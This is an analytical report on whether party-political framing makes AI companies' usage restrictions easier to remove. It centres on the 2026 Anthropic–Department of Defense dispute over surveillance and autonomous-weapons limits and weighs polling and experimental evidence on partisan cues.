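# How partisan framing affects the durability of AI companies' safety restrictions

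## What usage restrictions are and what can bring them down

A usage restriction is an AI developer's rule against using its model for a stated purpose, such as designing weapons or tracking people without their consent. The developer may write the rule into a public policy or a contract, build it into software around the model, or train the model to refuse. In 2026, some of these rules became a subject of party politics in the United States. People who draft or rely on them now need to know whether a party's hostility makes a restriction easier to remove, or whether the customer's wishes and competitors' offers would have led to its removal anyway.

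Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) on terms that ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human taking part. The Department demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a supply-chain-risk designation. This is a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it bars the product from specified defence work. An appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil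 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Four forms of restriction

Most people encounter restrictions in a published policy that they must accept to use the service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, bars users from developing weapons, tracking a person's movements without consent or using Claude for predictive policing. Company staff monitor for breaches and may warn offenders or slow, suspend or end their access. The developer alone decides what the policy says and can change it within weeks. In 2025, according to its *Usage policy update*, Anthropic replaced a blanket limit on political content with narrower rules against deception and voter targeting, because users had complained that the old wording hindered policy research and civic education. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* records a further rewrite in October 2026,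 effective 12 November.

A government customer's contract may differ considerably from the public text. Anthropic reserves the right to agree other restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining protections adequate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling in one of Anthropic's two suits against the government, shows how far the two can diverge. By January 2026 the terms for the Department's work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still ruled out the two contested uses.

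Contract terms should be more durable than policies because both sides must consent to any change. A large customer can still reopen them whenever the parties discuss new work. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them in the negotiation, before the President had posted anything about the company. Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael then traded emails and draft language about the remaining two from 4 December to 4 March.

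A contract term also depends on the customer keeping its promise. The court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the Department's usage terms and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

Technical safeguards are software that runs alongside the model, detects forbidden requests in real time and sometimes blocks the answer. Whoever operates the software can change it, even for a single customer. Anthropic, for example, offers adjusted safeguards to users who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program. Such changes don't require retraining the model, so they can presumably be made quickly. Where the model runs matters more, because a safeguard that works on the developer's own servers may do very little on a customer's. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that assigns risk scores to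 prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

Trained refusals are the slowest to change. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and the model keeps that behaviour wherever it runs. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once it is on the Department's systems. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Department test before the Department uses it. But a developer can avoid the refusals it trained into one model by supplying a different one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into refusals because it was using the commercial Claude instead of a version tailored to government, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to enable the uses it needed.

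For the Department's work, the two restrictions in the 2026 dispute existed only as contract language. Deleting them would have changed what the Department had promised but not the software, although Amodei's word for them, "safeguards", suggests technical controls.

### Surviving in name and surviving in effect

A restriction is durable if it stays in force and keeps its effect after someone with power or money asks for its removal. A restriction's age is weak evidence of durability, since it may have lasted for years only because nobody important wanted it removed.

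The definition has two parts because a restriction can meet one and fail the other. Suppose a developer sells a model to a city's police under a contract that forbids using it to identify faces in a crowd, and the mayor wants the ban lifted. The developer keeps the sentence but adds "except as the law allows". The city has no law on the matter, so the police start scanning crowds. The restriction has survived in name because its words remain, but not in effect, because it no longer prevents the use the developer meant to rule out. If the developer had instead deleted the sentence and delivered a model that cannot process images, the restriction would have survived in effect but not in name.

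An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's own policy. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, argued that the law restricts the government little. Its anonymous writers, who had consulted an expert in national security law, knew of no rules specific to autonomous weapons except the Pentagon's own, chiefly Directive 3000.09. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. On surveillance, the government may buy data about Americans from private companies and analyse it in bulk, with exceptions such as certain phone location records. A contract could therefore reject mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in its preamble and still permit a good deal of both.

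OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, rejects that reading of its contract. It relies on the contract's wording, technical safeguards and running its models only in the cloud. The writers granted that the technical safeguards might hold if OpenAI has the right to block lawful uses, but said the company had disclosed too little for them to judge.

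### Three pressures

A buyer may press a company to drop a restriction because it wants the forbidden use, or because it refuses to let a supplier decide the matter, even if it has no immediate plan for that use. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that no vendor would hold "any veto power" over the Department. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and gave the company no part in operational decisions. Neither of the buyer's motives has to be partisan. A memorandum that Hegseth issued on 9 January required "any lawful use" language in every contract through which the Department obtains AI services, so it covered friendly and unfriendly suppliers alike.

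Competitors can also undercut a restriction, winning the customer by accepting uses that the first supplier refuses. At the 24 February meeting, by an account that the government has not disputed, Hegseth said the Department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A developer in that position can give way and keep the business, or hold firm and lose the customer, leaving its restriction in force for everyone except the one buyer who wanted to break it. The second outcome may be little better for the public than the first, since people presumably care more about whether the surveillance happens than about whose model is used.

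Politicians may also gain from attacking a restriction, whether or not they care about the use it prevents. This is easiest once the restriction has a party label, meaning that the public associates it, or the company that holds it, with one political party. In his post of 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to dictate to the military. He did not argue for surveilling Americans or for taking humans out of the decision to kill. A day earlier, Amodei had pointed out that government purchases of Americans' data had drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. It seems that a restriction with support from both parties can still pick up a label from the company that wrote it.

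### Why the pressures are hard to tell apart

Each of the three pressures would be expected to remove either the restriction or the supplier. In February 2026, all three arrived within hours of each other. Hegseth had set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on the 27th. Trump posted at 3:47 p.m., Hegseth followed a little over an hour later, and the agreement with OpenAI came that night. Some of the people involved were acting in two capacities at once. The President, for example, commands the armed forces that wanted the model and leads the party whose supporters read his post.

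The Department's demand dates from autumn 2025, before the President's post, so the post did not prompt it. On the morning of 4 March, five days after Trump had written that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, Michael, the Department's negotiator, emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." If Michael still thought a deal was near after Trump had ruled one out, the Department's interest as a buyer was at least partly separate from the political attack.

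Other details fit either a partisan or a non-partisan explanation. The Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the Federal Housing Finance Agency all moved to drop Claude within days, which looks political because none of them has an obvious need for autonomous weapons. But on 24 February Hegseth had threatened a ban reaching other agencies to get Anthropic to sign, and a buyer with no interest in party advantage might make the same threat. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised it. That motive fits none of the three pressures neatly, and it need not be partisan, because an administration can also punish a critic from its own party.

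One could separate the causes by comparing cases in which one pressure changes and the other two stay roughly the same. For example, two suppliers might hold the same restriction and face the same buyer, while the public associates only one of them with the opposition. If the buyer demands that both remove the restriction, the partisan label is not needed to explain the demand. If it demands removal only from the labelled supplier, the label probably matters. A change of government offers another test. If officials of the other party press just as hard for the forbidden use, the old label is unlikely to be their reason. The effect of competition could be tested using cases where only one company can do the work. If a buyer accepts a limit there but rejects the same limit where it has a choice of vendors, it is responding to the availability of alternatives.

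All of these comparisons will be imperfect because companies differ in much besides their politics, a new administration brings new wars and new officials, and there are few cases. A comparison that looks only at whether a restriction survived could also miss some effects of the party label. For example, the label could have played no part in the Department's demand for "all lawful uses" but a large part in the severity of what followed the refusal.

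Someone judging a particular restriction can work through the following questions in order.

1. What form does the restriction take, who can change it, and does it still prevent the use it names?
2. Has the restriction, or the company that holds it, acquired a party label, and who attached it?
3. Have voters taken up that label, or does it circulate mainly among politicians and commentators?
4. What can a government buyer do to a supplier that refuses, beyond taking its business elsewhere?
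5. Which of those measures will courts stop, and how long will they take?
6. Will competitors accept the use that this developer forbids?
7. How did similar limits fare in content moderation, in encryption and in earlier military and police contracts, where the mix of pressures was different?
8. What would make this restriction costly to remove, whether a statute, a technical design or support in both parties?

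## How a restriction acquires a party label

American politicians had few settled party positions on AI before 2023, so the early years are useful for studying how such positions form. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines that period through a survey of state legislators and four case studies of state laws. It covers legislation, not companies' own rules, so some of the findings may not apply to usage restrictions.

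In December 2021, researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators. Only 129 took part, about 2%. They came from 44 states and resembled the whole population fairly well, except that Republicans were overrepresented (65% of respondents against 54% of all legislators). Legislators who answer a survey about AI are presumably more interested in it than their colleagues. Of the respondents, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two views, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address.

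For the case studies, the researchers examined the hearings, testimony and votes on four of the five AI regulations that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. They concluded that four things can trigger a partisan dispute: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which policy field the issue falls in.

### The four triggers

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment software shows how redefining a problem can make a restriction less partisan. Courts use this software to estimate how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. Supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept the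 public's right to inspect them, and passed the bill with support from both parties. The parties were already arguing about racial bias, but opacity was a new problem on which neither had a position.

In Illinois, the choice of policy tool affected party support for AI rules. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers that relied on AI alone to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small bloc of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it had no enforcement provisions. In the survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

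Two Colorado bills drew very different witnesses. On a 2021 bill about AI in insurance pricing, insurers and chambers of commerce testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. Six academics testified for a 2022 bill limiting facial recognition in schools and policing, and only two witnesses testified against it. Some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

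A new issue may inherit the positions that parties already hold in the policy field where it is placed, such as crime, defence or consumer protection. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the risks of self-driving cars outweighed the benefits (28% and 31%). The gap was much wider for police use of AI (51% and 18%) and military use of autonomous weapons (65% and 29%). The researchers use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the field where a proposal has the best chance. They think Colorado's facial recognition bill did better because it covered schools as well as the police, which kept it out of the usual dispute about crime.

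The Colorado comparison can't show which trigger mattered most, because the two bills differed in subject, witnesses and whom they regulated. The researchers also studied only bills that passed, so they may have missed cases where a party dispute killed a bill.

Jacobson and colleagues argue that agreement narrowed as AI became tied to issues the parties already disagreed on, lobbying became better coordinated, and legislators moved from notices and consent forms to rules with real costs. Some of the early agreement may have been shallow, because Republicans may have accepted light rules to head off stricter ones, while Democrats saw the same rules as a first step.

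A usage restriction fits this scheme awkwardly. It is a term in a private company's contract, so the standard Republican objection to government regulation doesn't apply. But it forbids something outright, and both restrictions Anthropic refused to give up concern fields where the parties may already differ. The partisan gap on autonomous weapons, for instance, existed more than three years before the Department began using the government version of Claude.

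### When people dislike the remedy

The choice of policy tool can also change what people believe about the problem. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of whether people discount a problem when the proposed remedy conflicts with their politics. In one experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the remedy relied on the free market. Democrats' answers did not vary with the remedy.

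Liberals showed a similar aversion on gun policy. Participants who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, and the researchers wanted larger samples.

*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) examined issues on which liberals and conservatives did not initially differ. In four experiments, people began to disagree about how much an issue mattered once the researchers paired it with a liberal or conservative solution. They exaggerated problems when they liked the solution and dismissed them when they disliked it.

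In the Claude dispute, the remedy is a company's limit on what the armed forces may do. Someone who resents such a limit may decide AI surveillance is not much of a danger, while an opponent of the administration may decide the danger is more urgent than they had thought. This is an extrapolation, because neither team tested usage restrictions.

Who proposes the remedy may matter too. In Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About*, Kafka and Campbell give the example of childhood obesity, which was hard to disagree about until Michelle Obama championed school lunch reform. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs*, a study of responses to COVID-19, offers firmer evidence. It found that dislike of the other party politicised apparently neutral issues but had little effect on issues that were already political. If the same is true of AI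 restrictions, a party label would change more minds about a restriction the parties had not already disagreed on than about one on autonomous weapons.

### How Anthropic got its label

Anthropic's conflict with the second Trump administration began over state regulation of AI, not military use. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the company was lobbying Congress against a provision to stop states from regulating AI. White House staff working on AI were angry and had come to see the company as an obstacle. OpenAI and Google had pushed for the provision, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

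The Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to *Anthropic*, a newsletter article that Harbath (2026) drafted with Claude's help. Nearly every Republican senator therefore voted for the outcome Anthropic wanted. The company had broken with the White House on this issue without taking a distinctively Democratic position.

Anthropic's choice of people gave critics stronger grounds for calling it partisan. The company had hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra from the Biden administration and made Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, an adviser. Officials complained about the hires at a White House meeting, Albergotti reported, though the company also employed a lobbyist, Mary Croghan, who had worked for Republicans. The Information reported that in June Anthropic called off hiring a Republican for its top government relations job and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.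 The Daily Beast pointed out that the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz was an early funder. Amodei himself had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited in TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Six days later, in Harbath's account, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "backdoor Woke AI" rules through Democratic states, and said that its links to Moskovitz and Reed Hastings, another large Democratic donor, were probably no coincidence. Amodei replied the next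 day that the company agreed with the administration on "key areas of AI policy" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official*, 2025).

The charge of regulatory capture should be considered separately from its politics. Complying with dozens of state laws costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs a large developer, so rules that Anthropic sincerely believes in could still protect it from smaller competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders were not faking their fears. His judgment answers the accusation of bad faith but not the point about costs. A better reply to the capture charge is that OpenAI and Google, which could also afford to comply, lobbied for the ban on state laws. We would expect them to have welcomed state regulation if it mainly protected large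 developers.

### What "woke" came to cover

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order covered what models say, not which uses their suppliers forbid. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials close to Sacks looked into whether Claude counted as "woke". In October, Sacks applied the word "woke" to state regulation.

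Hegseth extended the theme to military use on 12 January 2026, in a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. He said that "equitable AI" and other "DEI and social justice infusions" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion) were finished at the Department. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that in the same passage he ruled out "AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Bloomberg's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) reported that he attacked "woke" AI. News coverage later cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California linked the remark about fighting wars to the Department's talks with Anthropic.

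By then, politicians were using much the same vocabulary to criticize a model's answers, a company's lobbying and a limit on military use. These are separate complaints, since a model could give neutral answers and still come with a contract that forbids autonomous weapons. A listener who heard only the word "woke" would have no reason to suspect that the complaint about military use concerned whether a human must make the decision to kill.

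### The order of events

The Department had worked under terms that included both military restrictions since it began using Claude Gov in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Department appeared to have no objection to the terms before the dispute. In July, two months after reports of White House anger at the company, the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. It privately asked Anthropic to remove the restrictions that autumn, and the disagreement became public in January 2026. Sacks had attacked the company as partisan three months before that, so a public dispute over these two restrictions cannot be the source of the label.

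In September 2025, Albergotti reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because its policy prohibited domestic surveillance. The policy limited use by the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, based on politics.

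The officials had some grounds for complaint. Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" for police work, which left the company to decide what the term covered. OpenAI's policy prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring", which implied that legal monitoring was acceptable. In some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so contractors could not simply switch. Agencies that buy ordinary office software also don't expect the vendor to decide how they may use it. The evidence of political bias is thinner. Albergotti reports that the company's position had long been in effect, and his article gives no example of Anthropic allowing a Democratic administration a use that it refused the current one.

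The label came before the Department's private demand and could still have prompted it. The July award counts against this, because the Department signed with the company, with both restrictions in place, when White House staff already disliked it. In his January memorandum, Hegseth also demanded "any lawful use" terms from every supplier, whether or not it had a party label.

More likely, the label affected how officials explained Anthropic's refusals. People who already saw the company as an opponent could easily explain a vague surveillance rule as opposition, and the refusals deepened their hostility. If so, a restriction can acquire its company's party label without any change to its wording, and refusals based on that restriction can reinforce the label.

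### Early signs and false alarms

People who object to a restriction on its merits usually discuss its wording, its cost or the work it blocks. If critics instead focus on the company's staff and donors, or borrow a word from an older party dispute, their objection may be partisan. Treating two companies differently over the same rule is stronger evidence of partisanship, but only if the wording matches, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's surveillance policies were worded differently.

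Another sign is that debate about a restriction moves from one policy field to another. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said they would support privacy legislation, a much smaller gap than on police use of AI. A surveillance rule is probably safer while politicians debate it as a matter of privacy than once they debate its effect on immigration raids. Opposition politicians who adopt a company's restriction as their own cause may also help to give it a party label, even if they mean to protect it.

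Some hostility to restrictions has little to do with party. In early February 2026, Under Secretary Michael complained to the press that a company can't sell AI to the Department and then stop the Department from using it to do its work, an objection that a buyer from either party might raise.

A party-line vote on some other AI bill is also weak evidence, as Colorado's two votes a year apart suggest, and so are surveys about AI in general. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults, whose beliefs about AI tended to follow their party preferences. The questions were about jobs, prices and product quality, and people's views on those need not predict their views on autonomous weapons.

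An attack by a single official may fade when that person moves on. Sacks was stepping back from day-to-day involvement by June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but by then the President himself had called Anthropic "woke".

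## Measuring how far the label has reached voters

Politicians can quarrel over a usage restriction for months before their supporters take sides, and sometimes the supporters never do. A restriction may last longer in that case, because officials who attack it presumably risk more if their own voters like it. Pollsters usually measure division by the party gap, which here means the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who do. A gap alone is poor evidence that voters associate the restriction with a party, since Democrats and Republicans may disagree about military force for reasons that have nothing to do with AI companies. Better evidence would be a gap that widens when people learn where their party's leaders stand, in an otherwise identical question.

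### A survey from just before the break

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, paid Morning Consult to survey 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026. That was the day before Amodei refused the Department's demand and two days before Trump's post. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans wanted a human to always make the final decision before lethal force is used.

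Morning Consult found that 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans agreed, in general terms, that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. It also asked whether AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or should have to give the military full access for the sake of national security. On this question, 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans favoured letting companies ban such uses.

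Support was 15 points lower on the specific question than on the general one among Democrats (58% versus 73%) and 22 points lower among Republicans (43% versus 65%). The party gap grew from 8 points to 15, but most of the drop was common to both parties. If about a third of the sample belonged to each party, as in a Morning Consult poll the following month, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so a 7-point rise is close to what chance alone could produce.

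ITIF says support narrows when the question becomes more specific. But the second question also introduced a national security argument and asked what companies may do instead of what they ought to do. A Republican who cares more about military strength than most Democrats do would probably change her answer more than they would after hearing that argument, even if she had never heard of Anthropic.

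A change of wording alone can't show the effect of a party label. The same people answered both questions on the same day, so they knew as much about the parties' positions each time. The label could explain the difference only if the second question reminded them of it, and ITIF's description of that question mentions no party or politician. To isolate the label's effect, a pollster has to vary the label and keep the rest of the wording fixed.

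More than half of respondents (56%) had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and 12% had heard "a lot". Among Republicans who knew of the dispute, 44% thought penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security, 39% thought it was government overreach and 16% were unsure. Among Democrats who knew of the dispute, 57% called the penalty overreach.

### Polls that named the two sides

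Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports very different results. The firm, which names no outside sponsor, surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, after the formal designation. It told respondents that Anthropic limits military uses to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth thinks AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic's position holds "across party lines", which its own figures contradict.

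The 39% of Republicans who saw overreach in February and the 14% who backed Anthropic in March were answering different questions, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that Trump's post turned Republicans against the company. A Republican could agree with Hegseth about military access and still think the punishment went too far. The February figure also covers only people who had heard of the dispute.

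The March question also combined Hegseth's name with an argument about duty, so nobody can tell which of the two influenced people. Some comments that Change Research collected from Republicans suggest that the argument had some effect. One man compared Anthropic to a company that makes forks and forbids customers to use them right-handed, which is a customer's complaint that a Democrat might also make.

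Other pollsters found wide gaps without mentioning Anthropic or Hegseth. Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters from 6 to 8 March whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes warrantless surveillance, published the results in a press release, *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March and reported the results in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its questions on military AI named no company or politician.

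| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should make the final decision on lethal force | ITIF | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits | ITIF | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| Companies may restrict uses, against full military access | ITIF | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Government should not compel access to analyse citizens' data | Data for Progress | 74% | 52% | 22 |
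| Government should not compel access for military operations | Data for Progress | 67% | 36% | 31 |
| Opposes military use of AI in surveillance for security | Quinnipiac University | 60% | 23% | 37 |
| Opposes military use of AI to select targets | Quinnipiac University | 72% | 27% | 45 |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 64 |

The 45-point gap on selecting targets shows that the parties can divide sharply over military AI even when the question names no politician. Part of that division probably predates the dispute, since the state legislators Jacobson and colleagues surveyed in 2021, under a Democratic president, were already far apart on autonomous weapons. But by March 2026 Trump was commander in chief, so the word "military" may have acted as a weak party cue.

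Most Republicans support AI target selection, and 81% want a human to make the final decision. These views are compatible because software can propose a target and an officer can approve or reject the strike. Anthropic's restriction concerned weapons that act with no human involvement, which is closer to the question of who makes the final decision, where the parties agreed. A critic who calls it a ban on military AI makes it seem to be about a question on which the parties disagree.

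Data for Progress made a cleaner comparison by using nearly the same statement twice and changing mainly the purpose. 36% of Republicans opposed compelling companies when the purpose was military operations, and 52% did when it was analysing citizens' personal data. Democratic opposition differed by only 7 points, which fits the earlier finding that the policy field affects how far the parties divide. When asked about renewing a foreign surveillance law, 41% of Republicans wanted to add limits on government purchases of personal data, and another 26% did not want to renew the law.

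Question wording can even reverse a partisan gap. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. More Republicans (48%) than Democrats (42%) said limited regulation was riskier. The 6-point difference could be chance in a sample of that size, but it doesn't suggest that Republicans are enthusiastic about unregulated AI companies.

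Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) is less useful for this purpose because it gives no results by party. Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults for the group from 6 to 8 March, and 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The group had a stake in the dispute. Its president and vice president of policy had both signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation (Rocco, *New Poll*, 2026).

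Its poll also asked what the government should do if a company refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Of respondents, 41% would negotiate limits, 16% would ban the company from doing business in the country, 12% would require it to allow those uses, and 31% weren't sure. The poll did not offer the option of buying from another company, which is what a dissatisfied customer would normally do.

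### What people think of the companies

Voters might dislike Anthropic without changing their minds about its restrictions, so its reputation has to be measured separately. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the most visible companies in America by reputation. Axios reported that Anthropic came 15th in the May 2026 edition, with only a 1-point difference between Republicans' and Democrats' scores. OpenAI came 68th, and its score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point higher in 2024. These are points on a reputation score, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the table. A better comparison is the average gap between the parties for the ten highest-rated companies, which was 2.3 points according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

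Anthropic's result is some evidence that the label had not reached voters, but the timing weakens it. The Harris Poll (2026) collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, and most of that period came before Trump's post. About 325 people rated each company. If about 100 of them came from each party, the poll could not reliably distinguish a 1-point gap from a gap of several points. Raters also had to be at least somewhat familiar with the company, which excluded the people most likely to depend on a politician's description of it.

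OpenAI's gap is harder to dismiss, and no comparable presidential attack explains it. Its agreement with the Department can't explain much either, because collection of the ratings ended only four days later. The Harris Poll attributes the wider pattern to Democrats' growing distrust of AI companies and the administration's embrace of the technology. Apparently, a company can also gain a partisan reputation by being on good terms with a government.

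Later polls give little sign that the dispute divided voters over AI in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same people, one from 17 February to 20 March and the other from 16 June to 19 July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, so the gap went from 24 points to 22. The first survey began before the break and ended after it, so it isn't a clean baseline, and neither survey covered companies' own restrictions. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers.

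Many people still knew too little about Anthropic to have an opinion on its politics. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 51% of adults had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT.

### Republicans who disagree with their leaders

A party cue works best when the party's leaders agree, and Republican leaders disagree about AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* describes a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and samples from five Republican states and Michigan. Trump voters in the Republican states were more likely to support candidates who would protect children from AI harms. They were less likely to support candidates who wanted federal law to stop states from regulating AI, even though the White House and Republican leaders in Congress had pushed for such a law.

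The survey also asked voters about statements by prominent people. They agreed more with Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who called AI a threat, than with the AI investor Marc Andreessen, who praised it. The institute opposes the attempt to override state laws, and it surveyed people about regulation and liability, not military use. Its findings are good evidence that Republican voters don't automatically follow their leaders on AI, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's two restrictions.

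In May, Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters to choose between the positions of two Trump officials. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 71% preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe", while 12% preferred Sacks's line that the government should "let the private sector cook". The question called the companies "Big Tech", which probably reduced support for Sacks's position. Still, Republicans could choose oversight without siding against the administration, which they could not do in Change Research's question about Hegseth.

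Trump's name did not clearly increase support in the same poll. About 76% supported a plan for government tests of advanced AI before release, which the question attributed to him. About 85% supported independent audits, which the question attributed to no one. The proposals differ, so this comparison has the same flaw as ITIF's two questions.

Republicans were also divided on the forbidden uses. In ITIF's survey, 48% said the United States must develop AI-controlled weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, while 34% wanted to ban them. On AI-powered mass surveillance, 45% thought it too dangerous and 40% thought it necessary. A Republican official who removes a restriction on surveillance would therefore go against a large part of his own party, at least until a partisan cue changes their view.

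### How much a party cue moves people

Experiments can show how far such a cue might change opinion, because researchers randomly assign who sees it. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison 2021), partisans read about a proposal to privatise air traffic control or to change state taxes. Some read no party positions, while others read that their own party supported the proposal and the other party opposed it. Across three experiments, reading the party positions raised support by about 8 percentage points.

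Another group also read that lobbying or donations had influenced their party's position, which cut the cue's effect roughly in half. Whether the lobbyists were the party's usual allies made little difference. In a fourth experiment, however, the cue raised support by 12 points without the claim about donors and by 10 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling Republicans that a rival company's lobbying prompted an attack on a restriction might therefore weaken the attack, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on.

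Real news may move people less than these experiments suggest. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, took 70 published articles about political proposals and made a second version of each without the party cues. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Ordinary articles contain more policy detail than experimental texts and often signal the parties' positions less clearly. Change Research's question was closer to an experimental text, with two named sides and a sentence about each, so its 64-point gap may overstate how divided people are when they just follow the news.

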